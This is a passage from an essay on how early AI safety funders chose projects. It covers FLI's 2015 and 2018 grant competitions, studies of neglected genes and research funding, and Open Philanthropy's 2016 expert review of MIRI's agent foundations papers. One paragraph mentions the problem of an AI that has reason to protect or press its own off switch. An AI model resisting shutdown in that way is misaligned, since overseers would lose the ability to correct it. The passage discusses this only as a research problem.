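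The diseases with middling leads might simply have been harder to solve. To check, the team used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a version of it, because experiments on mice are cheaper. Luck largely determines whether those genes turn out to be middling leads for a particular disease. Diseases for which they were middling leads also had fewer breakthroughs and longer delays. A weakness remains, because a gene's score depends partly on how many sources support its link to the disease, so it partly measures how much attention researchers have given it.

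As in the experiment, competition mattered. A middling early lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points among the diseases with the fewest scientists, but had no significant effect among those with the most. If this carried over to AI safety, middling early leads would have done the most harm when the field was small.

Convenience shapes gene research in other ways too. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) predicted how many papers each human gene had received, using only its physical, chemical and biological features. With 15 features, their predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the actual numbers, where 1 would be perfect. These features include the gene's length and how abundant its protein is in cells, which affect how easy the gene is to study with traditional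 methods.

Early attention also lasted. The 16% of genes that scientists had written about by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, while 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full paper. Some of this concentration is justified. By two genetic measures of importance, the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to matter as the least-studied ones, but they received 13 times the attention.

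The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers exploratory grants that don't require preliminary data. Stoeger and colleagues also found that papers from these grants were about as concentrated on a small set of genes as the rest of the literature, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the grants' papers. This is awkward for critics of output-based funding, because asking applicants for less evidence did not, by itself, lead them to study neglected genes. Perhaps reviewers still preferred familiar genes, or perhaps few people proposed anything else.

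A later study suggests that researchers do some of the narrowing themselves. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, neglected genes often turn up as hits in large experiments, but the scientists drop them when they write up the results. This resembles the flinching Wentworth describes, although a scientist might also drop an unfamiliar gene because there is little to say about it.

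Geneticists can scan whole genomes to see which genes matter for a disease, whether or not anyone has written about them. Stoeger and colleagues also found that for 83% of the genes without a paper, data already existed that would help someone design an experiment. They therefore had evidence for both halves of claim (c), that some neglected genes were important and that researchers could have started work on them. No comparable evidence exists for the hard problems of AI alignment, so AI safety's critics have to assume both.

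### The price of a change of subject

Claim (b) also assumes that money can move researchers from one problem to another. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money this takes, using calls for proposals in which the NIH set aside funds for a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. He compared each call with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied, to infer how much expected grant money makes up for changing direction.

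Getting scientists to change what they study takes a lot of money. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for general readers, Myers (2019) reports that the funding calls offered roughly $2–3 million each. Scientists would need to expect about $4 million before they changed their work by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year.

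In the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to past work influenced who applied far more than money did. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a funding call's topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

Winning NIH funding changed what scientists worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

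FLI's first grants averaged about $190,000 per team. Myers's dollar figures don't carry over directly to computer science or mathematics, because biomedical laboratories are expensive. Still, grants of this size probably didn't lead many established professors to abandon their research programs for new ones. It seems more likely that they applied with projects close to what they already did. If so, FLI's money drew few of them away from hard problems, but a call for conceptual research with the same budget wouldn't have drawn many toward those problems either.

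The estimates come from scientists who already had a body of work to compare with each funding call. A student choosing a first research topic has little earlier work to give up, so a small grant or a single job offer might decide the topic. Changing direction becomes harder later, so that first choice could last for much of a career. If output-based funding steered AI safety toward easy problems, it probably did so mainly by influencing newcomers.

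## What the funders of 2015 to 2017 asked for and what they paid for

FLI's 2015 competition is the best place to check claims (a) and (b), because FLI published its criteria, its rules for renewing grants and a summary of every winning project. Open Philanthropy later published its opinion of the winners.

### What FLI asked for

FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million for projects lasting up to three years. FLI wanted applicants to make their impact easy to evaluate by listing what they would produce each year, such as publications, algorithms, software or events.

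Reviewers had to rate proposals by expected benefit per dollar, and FLI gave them eight factors to weigh. Two were whether the work was feasible in the time available and whether the investigator was qualified to do it. Both favor people who already know how to do what they propose. When no one knows how to start on a problem, no applicant is obviously qualified to solve it or can show that it will take three years.

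Other terms favored the kind of work that critics say funders neglected. FLI prioritized research that would help keep AI safe even if it became far more capable than it was then. Research on a near-term problem could qualify, but only if solving that problem was likely to be an important first step toward a long-term solution.

FLI also accepted high-risk research. Reviewers were to multiply a project's chance of success by its importance if it succeeded, so a project that would probably fail could still win funding if success was important enough. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, the hard problem would score higher whenever a hard result was worth more than 12 easy ones.

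FLI tried not to duplicate ordinary science funding, and wanted to support research that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. It warned that proposals suited to its grants would generally be a poor fit for the US National Science Foundation. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject.

FLI was more demanding about results once it had awarded a grant. According to its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), a committee would review every multi-year grant annually, based on a progress report. FLI warned that the committee would probably end some grants, reduce others and offer more money for a few.

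This is close to the yearly review in the worked example, but FLI's standard was looser. Researchers had to show that their work was "progressing appropriately" and still fit the spirit of the proposal. A committee could have counted Alice's account of why her problem is hard as appropriate progress, or insisted on a paper.

### From 300 applications to 37 grants

FLI released the call on January 22, 2015, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), and asked for summaries of 300 to 500 words by March 1. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that FLI had received about 300 applications despite the short notice, for a total of about $100 million.

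Expert reviewers screened the summaries, and FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants to send full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially. A panel that included Amodei, as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, then met in late June and chose 37 winners, about one in eight of the original applicants.

Pressure on budgets may have affected the outcome as much as the request for a list of products. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), finalists had heard that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds.

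The staff thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. Only two of the winning summaries mention it. That doesn't fit the simplest version of the streetlight critique, because deep learning was one of the fastest-moving parts of AI in 2015, and a funder who wanted only visible output would probably have funded more of it.

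### What the 37 projects were about

The table below sorts the projects by what each team mainly proposed to do in its published summary. Each project appears once, under these rules:

- Reliability covers attempts to make existing kinds of AI software more dependable, secure or understandable.
- Values covers attempts to get machines to learn or follow human preferences, intentions or ethics.
- Advanced AI covers technical work mainly about machines that modify themselves or reach human-level intelligence.
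- Society covers policy, law, economics, research ethics and forecasting, whatever kind of AI they concern.
- Events covers workshops, conferences and teaching.

The amounts come from FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). They add up to $6.7 million, slightly less than the $7 million that FLI announced.

| Topic | Projects | Amount | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 9 | $1.56 million | Detecting when a system faces a situation it wasn't built for |
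| Values | 9 | $1.46 million | Learning what people want from their imperfect choices |
| Advanced AI | 4 | $0.58 million | Designing an AI that lets its programmers correct its goals |
| Society | 11 | $2.65 million | Keeping AI weapons under human control |
| Events | 4 | $0.45 million | A summer program for gifted high school students |

A few projects could go in a different row. David Parkes of Harvard, for example, proposed applying economic theory to systems of many interacting AIs, which is partly computer science. Moving a project or two would not change the overall pattern.

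The society projects received 40% of the money. More than half of that was a $1.5 million grant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge center on policy for AI that exceeds human abilities.

The share of technical research money that went to accident problems depends on which values projects count as accident work. Reliability work alone received 43%, and adding all the values work brings the total to 84%. Some values projects clearly belong with the accident problems. For example, Daniel Weld of the University of Washington wanted planning programs to distinguish good side effects from bad ones, which is the problem of the robot and the vase.

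Other grants are harder to classify. The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell's team at Berkeley, which wanted machines to infer people's preferences while allowing for human limitations. For example, the team pointed out that we haven't cured cancer, but that doesn't show we don't care about it. Researchers could begin studying this problem with ordinary experiments, but a solution would matter most for AI that reasons better than we do.

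Agent foundations got only 4% of all the money and 8% of the money for technical research, with $250,000 going to Fallenstein and $36,750 to Kumar.

FLI also paid for a rival to their approach. A team led by Bas Steunebrink at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, argued that mathematical proofs about self-modifying machines rest on unrealistic assumptions. Such proofs also run into Löb's theorem, which in this setting makes a machine lose trust in its own successors. The team proposed machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep those that experience supports. It received $196,650 to work out how to guide and test such machines as they grow more capable.

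Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, received a grant of $119,670 to work out how to divide effort between near-term and long-term safety problems. In his proposal, he described something very like the streetlight effect, warning that people are "near-sighted" and better at answering questions that are close at hand. But he also gave a reason to start with near-term problems, because work on them can only be done now, while more people can join the work on long-term problems later.

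At least ten of the 37 projects were mainly about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and they received about $2.5 million. FLI therefore put a good deal of money into work on the long-term future. But most of that money paid for policy and forecasting, and the critics' complaint is mainly about technical problems.

### Open Philanthropy's opinion of the winners

Open Philanthropy staff graded many of the projects after a year and a half of work, in the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The technical judgments came largely from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy.

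Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy, some of which might have gone ahead anyway.

Another eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Staff thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work without FLI's money. Staff also expected two grants for training programs to be valuable.

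This accounts for at most 29 of the 37 projects, and the update gives no grade for the rest. Staff left most projects unnamed to avoid damaging anyone's reputation. They also had low confidence in their judgments because they had not evaluated the projects in depth.

The grades don't show whether the winners were working on the right problems. Dewey singled out the top four for their effect on the growth of the field, and a popular project on an easy problem could help the field grow as much as a deep project could.

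They are more useful for claim (b), which is about what researchers would otherwise have done. If eight recipients would have done much the same work anyway, FLI's money did not draw them away from hard problems. The same is true of any academics who relabeled existing research as safety work. FLI had forbidden this, but it worried Open Philanthropy more by 2017. The researchers on the nine promising projects that needed FLI's money are more likely to have changed direction, but the update doesn't say what they would have worked on instead.

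Staff were also surprised by how little many of the projects cost. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one graduate student and too little to pay someone to work full-time on a new problem, hard or easy. This fits the earlier finding that established scientists need large sums to change direction.

Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the eight or so projects that would have ranked too low to win grants without its money. After reading their first-year reports, staff thought six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. A project like Alice's could easily have been one of those two.

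In 2015, the staff said they did not expect to know with confidence how far the projects were succeeding, because the full benefits would come from the long-term development of the field. They still planned to track publications and conference presentations.

The staff's own tastes may have mattered too. In 2015, they named four research directions as especially promising, though with low confidence: forecasting, making AI systems easier to understand, making them cope with unfamiliar situations, and getting them to recognize when they are unsure. The last three are easy to study in existing systems. A funder that chooses such topics because it thinks they are important will produce much the same field as one that chooses them for their visible results.

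### The 2018 competition

In 2015, FLI expected to focus later competitions on the areas that proved most successful. If it had, it would have applied output-based funding to whole subjects as well as to individual projects.

FLI instead limited its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Applicants had to study AGI directly or explain why their work was a necessary step toward making it safe. By the time FLI published the call in December 2017, many new research groups and possible funders had entered AI safety. FLI chose the limit because it observed that many of them concentrated on immediate or fairly short-term issues with existing machine learning.

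FLI again asked applicants, in almost the same words, to list what they would produce each year, and it kept the annual review. But its suggested topics were more ambitious. FLI's *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) lists 17, many based on either *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or MIRI's agent foundations agenda.

One topic was how to measure side effects without penalizing every disruption separately. Another was how to turn philosophical questions, such as those in decision theory, into mathematical criteria that a learning algorithm could satisfy. FLI also invited researchers to look for fundamental problems that nobody had thought of yet, though an applicant probably couldn't have said honestly what such a project would produce in its second year.

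Conn (2018) reported for FLI, in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, that ten teams shared $2 million. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, received $276,000 for a formal study of how to control "universal AI", an idealized agent that can learn to do well in any environment. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, received $78,289 to write AGI theorists a guide to utility functions, the mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants.

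These two grants made up 18% of the money, compared with 4% for Fallenstein and Kumar in the first competition. The comparison is rough because there were so few grants and only their titles to go by. Still, theory's share rose after FLI changed the subject of the competition but kept its request for outputs. This suggests that a funder's choice of subject can matter more than whether it asks for a list of products.

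### Open Philanthropy's principles and its larger grants

Open Philanthropy's stated principles were close to the opposite of output-based funding. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", it said it was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough.

The essay compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally good. It suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. One example was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives.

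Open Philanthropy didn't require strong evidence before making a grant, and it was prepared to disagree with most experts. Its leaders also feared that staff would favor legible work and avoid good grants they expected to have trouble justifying in public. To prevent this, staff first made the case for a grant internally, and other people wrote the public explanation after decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

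Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, also wrote in 2016 about changing his mind. He had once been pessimistic about any project unless it had good feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust, or a selection process, in which many people try different things and others copy whatever tangibly succeeds.

Karnofsky still thought both were powerful, but now saw reasonable hope for projects that had neither. A major influence was reading about the history of philanthropy, which had many cases of people who achieved a great deal mainly by thinking carefully. Wentworth later blamed the state of alignment research on almost exactly the selection process that Karnofsky had once wanted to see.

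A funder with principles like these can support obscure research but doesn't have to. Open Philanthropy's largest early technical grants went to well-known machine learning researchers. In 2016, it gave about $5.6 million over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2017, it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, more than four times the total awarded in FLI's first competition. Its early support for MIRI was much smaller.

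Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of the OpenAI grant to come from its partnership with the company, which included a board seat for Karnofsky, so this grant was not a payment for papers either. A critic could fairly object that both large grants went to people whose ability outsiders could easily recognize. That objection is about relying on reputation, which a funder could still do after dropping every demand for output.

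### Did the funders require publishable progress?

"Required publishable progress" is about half right as a description of FLI's terms. FLI made renewal depend on yearly progress and told applicants that a strong proposal would specify what the project would produce. But publications were only one of the products it suggested, and it did not require them for renewal. FLI later counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the first competition, which shows what it found worth reporting but not how it would have treated a team without any.

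The phrase fits Open Philanthropy less well. Its staff planned to track publications, but its principles explicitly allowed grants that had little supporting evidence and a high chance of failure. Claim (a) is therefore true only in a weaker form: FLI favored projects with foreseeable products, and both funders used visible output to track what happened to their money.

Claim (b) is much harder to check, because Open Philanthropy could not share the roughly 260 rejected proposals. Two of the 37 winners worked on agent foundations. If 16 of the 300 applications were on that subject, they succeeded about as often as the rest, but if 60 were, the reviewers rejected nearly all of them.

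According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 account, FLI funded both of the proposals MIRI submitted, Fallenstein's and a forecasting project by Katja Grace. Only about one in eight applicants succeeded, so the reviewers were evidently not hostile to the organization best known for conceptual research. But these results don't cover people who read the request for yearly products and decided not to apply.

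There is also no good evidence that anyone lost funding because of the annual reviews. Open Philanthropy's 2017 update mentions two projects with disappointing first years but no grant that the committee ended early.

No public record shows what the funders would have paid for under different rules. Musk gave the money after a conference at which leading AI researchers took AI safety seriously, and FLI promised a review like those of the major US science agencies. Without that promise, the $7 million might have gone to conceptual research, as the critics would have liked, or might not have gone to AI safety at all.

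## Whether funders could judge conceptual research: the 2016 review of MIRI

A funder who doesn't want to pay for papers needs another way to tell good research from bad. Defenders of the early funders say no reliable way existed for conceptual research. The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Holden Karnofsky had already assessed the organization in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. The institute wanted to develop a theory of how to give an extremely powerful AI goals that would be good for people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky declined to recommend it. He thought donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money.

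He had three main objections to the institute's ideas. The first was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute designed an AI's goals and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument that those goals were safe. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who later wrote about legible and illegible problems. Dai pointed out that cryptographers often find that a proof of security is wrong, or that it relies on the wrong definition of security.

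Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI. Google Maps finds and displays the best route, and the user decides whether to follow it. A far more powerful AI could work the same way, and could help people figure out how to build a safe AI that acts on its own. His last objection was that the theory would matter only if AI jumped suddenly to general intelligence. If specialized AI improved gradually, it might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless.

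Karnofsky's objections did not depend on how many papers the institute had published. But he also complained that it lacked impressive endorsements, published little for its size, and had passed up chances to test itself by achieving something outsiders would recognize. He suggested, among other things, that it develop useful innovations, ideally ones it could sell.

A critic would call that searching under the streetlight, since an institute that studies AI nobody can build yet has no obvious product to sell. Karnofsky's reason was that the institute's supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational, and he expected such people to have accomplished more. Unclear writing was also part of the problem. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were correct or that the institute had not clearly answered them in print.

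### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the research

The institute became MIRI in 2013 and turned to technical research, mainly on agent foundations. By 2016, Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers.

Open Philanthropy had trouble judging the research because it didn't always belong to a single academic field, and few people clearly had the right background. Its staff asked MIRI for five recent papers or results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, and favored work by newer employees because it would help show what an additional researcher might contribute.

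Four of the five were about logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory deals with missing information, but it assumes that a reasoner has unlimited time to think. A perfect reasoner would give a probability of 1 or 0 to the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7. Someone who can't do the calculation should presumably say 1/10, and their probabilities for the ten possible digits should add up to 1. MIRI wanted a general theory of such judgments.

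The other paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that reasons about itself. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version must do the same for its own successor. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that automatically proves the logical principles such a chain would need, for any number of versions chosen in advance.

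Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them read each of the four results that MIRI had written up as papers. Eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors, also wrote reviews. A fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI program, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, particularly why it might matter for safety. Finally, the advisors and the staff responsible for the grant met for a day to compare their impressions.

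As MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant, all four advisors had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The people assessing research on the hard problems had just helped write the standard list of accident problems. They presumably chose those problems because they thought they were the right ones to work on, though this doesn't show that they were unfair. Christiano, who had also written a paper with MIRI researchers, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

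### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, with less confidence, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research the funder might support. The total output under review seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisors generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to AI powerful enough to transform society.

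Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the larger grant. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year. The staff thought any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year could be justified, and they chose an amount they felt would accurately signal their attitude.

Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year. After two years, it would probably want a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. An easier-to-evaluate case would be a more legible one, but MIRI could have provided it without publishing more papers.

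### Where the reviewers agreed and disagreed

Reviewers recognized difficult technical work. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper called the results an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the advisors was also impressed, but rated the paper less promising than usual as safety research. The advisor expected future AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb and doubted that a problem about proving theorems would ever arise.

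*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* deals with predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer waits. Two outside reviewers disagreed about how hard the main results were to derive. One thought any competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The other thought it would take a junior professor or postdoc a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. But both doubted that the results were significant.

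Some reviewers also warned that their judgments might be wrong. An advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence*, another of the papers on logical uncertainty, thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. An outside reviewer of the same paper wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had only glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, and advised treating this opinion with great skepticism.

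The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* also gave an example of research that seemed more promising. Q-learning, a popular way to train programs by trial and error, makes them too optimistic about the situations they might reach. Researchers had recently found a correction, called double Q-learning, which also improved the programs' performance. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, agreed that this was a good area to work in. But he expected the many machine learning researchers to make progress there anyway, so he thought MIRI could contribute more by working on problems they were likely to ignore.

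### A prediction that the reviewers would be unimpressed

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Soares what he thought the reviewers would say. Soares published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He had warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

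| Paper | Predicted chance of a "good" outside review | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 10% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |

Soares expected most outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to say that the mathematics was correct but not clearly hard, and that they didn't quite understand what problem it was meant to solve. Open Philanthropy summarized MIRI's prediction more strongly, writing that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, unless they had much more discussion with MIRI than they had time for.

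If that is right, an unfavorable review says little about progress. Suppose a funder starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress. Suppose also that a reviewer will be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 95% of the time if it hasn't. (These rates are illustrative.) After one unimpressed review, the probability of progress is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

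Getting a review takes the funder some effort, and an unfavorable one only lowers the probability that MIRI has made progress from 50% to 46%. A favorable review would be much more informative, raising the probability from 50% to 80%, because reviewers write one 20% of the time if MIRI has made progress and only 5% of the time if it hasn't.

More reviews help only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Ten independent unimpressed reviews would lower the probability from 50% to 15%. If all ten reviewers missed the point for the same reason, such as training in the same field, the funder would learn hardly more from the ten reviews than from the first.

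MIRI had an obvious interest in making this prediction, and a group that had achieved nothing could have made it too. Open Philanthropy went ahead because it saw no compelling alternative beyond the steps it was already taking, such as long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers.

Some of the reviews were also surprising. Soares had given Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, so MIRI was not very good at guessing which of its work would impress people. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer then found several gaps in the proof and wrote that its validity could not be established. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The gaps were useful information about the quality of the work,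 and the reviewer didn't need to share any of MIRI's views to find them.

### Why good conceptual work might look easy

Before the review, MIRI sent Open Philanthropy an email in which Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect that reviewers would be unimpressed. He wrote that progress in AI safety mostly consists of getting clearer about the problems. One such problem is how to give an AI an off switch that it has no reason to protect or press. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had proposed making the AI indifferent to whether anyone uses the switch. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky considered it a lot of progress because it replaced a vague worry with a definite open problem.

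Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually work to have very simple cores that take perhaps three paragraphs to explain. He thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Where MIRI's current solutions looked hard, he took that as a sign that its researchers were still confused.

Open Philanthropy had asked the outside reviewers how long it would take someone else to derive similar results. If Yudkowsky is right, this is a poor measure of value, because an idea that takes years to find can be proved in an afternoon. But a funder can't just reward easy mathematics instead, since worthless papers often contain it too, and someone still has to recognize which simple ideas matter.

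MIRI's two least popular papers illustrate the difficulty. Soares agreed that neither was particularly compelling on its own. *Inductive Coherence* was about assigning probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* was about learning from patterns, such as how often each digit of π has appeared so far. Soares was interested because the obvious methods for these two tasks seemed incompatible.

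The attempt to reconcile the two papers' methods led to a more general result, logical induction, which MIRI announced soon afterward. Soares had thought of the two papers as a single result, but the outside reviewers assessed them separately. One of the advisors noticed the conflict between the methods and found it perhaps more interesting than the paper under review, but was not very optimistic about where it would lead.

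MIRI argued that the new result, logical induction, made the earlier papers look like steps in the right direction. If reviewers had missed this, either MIRI had explained the papers badly or nobody could easily have seen their importance from the papers alone. Only the second explanation supports the defense that funders could not judge conceptual research, because the researchers could correct a bad explanation. Logical induction also showed only that the papers led to better mathematics, so it gave an advisor who doubted the subject's relevance to safety no reason to change their mind.

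### Relevance, and a grant despite the verdict

Besides considering how impressive the papers were, Open Philanthropy asked its advisors whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, and how much it would help if the obstacle were real. One advisor was skeptical about the obstacle that Fallenstein and Kumar's paper addressed, but called the paper a meaningful step forward on it. Even perfect information about MIRI's progress would not have resolved that skepticism.

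However, the advisors could not settle the question of relevance by reading the papers more carefully, because the answer depended on predictions about AI. Soares guessed that two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors'. Compared with the advisors, he thought it would be harder to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change which kind of powerful AI came first.

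So far, the advisors appear to have been right on the second point. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are products of deep learning, and agent foundations has not changed that. The first disagreement is still unresolved. If Soares is right about it, the lack of a principled understanding is more dangerous now than in 2016, even though MIRI's research did not provide that understanding.

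Some of Open Philanthropy's own doubts rested on intuition. Its staff and advisors felt that safety research would work best when closely tied to the latest machine learning, with which MIRI had very little experience. They may well have been right, but this intuition favors accident problems before anyone has examined a particular piece of conceptual work.

The defenders' best evidence is that Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway. Its staff treated their verdict as uncertain, because MIRI had worked on AI risk for many years when few others did, and they could find few people clearly qualified to assess its work. They also wanted the field to include people who thought differently, and expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research they could support.

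Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognize MIRI for explaining early and in detail how hard it might be to give an AI the right goals. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. These reasons outweighed a worry that MIRI's undiplomatic style had sometimes put mainstream AI researchers off the subject. A funder who paid only for visible output would have had little reason to make the grant.

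Critics can reply that the verdict still mattered, since it was the main reason MIRI got only a third of the yearly amount under consideration. Both points are fair. Open Philanthropy still funded MIRI because it was uncertain, but the grant did not cover the new researchers MIRI wanted to hire.

### One favorable review and $3.75 million

In *Logical Induction*, published in September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a mathematical statement as a price in a market where simple computer programs trade. Their algorithm sets the prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They prove that these probabilities eventually respect both logical relationships and patterns. The obvious methods could not do both.

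In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, having reconsidered the size of its support sooner than it had expected. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one unnamed machine learning researcher. This person was interested in AI safety, and both machine learning researchers generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered them outstanding. The staff had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as excited about MIRI's work.

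On balance, the advisors' opinions still left the staff skeptical of the research, but the staff were now much more confident that it had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. They had also made several more grants in AI safety, and were less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

In the example above, one favorable review raises the probability of progress from 50% to 80%. But if nine other reviewers were unimpressed, and all ten were equally reliable and independent, the probability is 46%, about where it stood after a single unfavorable review. Open Philanthropy's change of mind is easier to justify if the new reviewer was a better judge than the others, or if logical induction was better than the earlier papers. Since nobody published the review, outsiders can't tell how much either factor contributed.

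The new grant averaged $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had turned down. If Open Philanthropy paid it in equal yearly installments, MIRI received about $1.75 million over the first two years instead of $3 million. The unfavorable review therefore reduced MIRI's funding for about a year but did not end it. The new grant was only an eighth the size of the one to OpenAI.

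Open Philanthropy changed its mind after the kind of endorsement Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. Relying on a respected expert lets a funder support research that its own staff can't follow, but the decision then depends on whether such an expert takes an interest, which is less likely for subjects far from the mainstream.

### How well expert review works in other fields

Reviewers often mark down unusual work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Across 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Those scores may have been right, since novel projects may well fail more often.

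The reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. These results give some reason to doubt the view MIRI's defenders tend to hold, that people who understood its subject better would have liked its work more. However, the experiment was on medical research, and the reviewers read proposals, not finished papers.

Expert review does help identify productive research, though. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse, roughly a typical difference between grants, led to 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. This held after they accounted for the researchers' previous publications and grants, so reviewers were noticing something in the proposals that a list of past papers would not show.

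This is only limited reassurance for AI safety funders. Li and Agha measured success by publications, citations and patents, so they showed that experts can predict legible results, but they could not check whether reviewers recognize valuable work that produces none of these. Running the same test on conceptual safety research would first require deciding which of it had succeeded, and Open Philanthropy's advisors and MIRI could not agree on that even after reading the papers.

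### Why experiments and proofs are easier to judge

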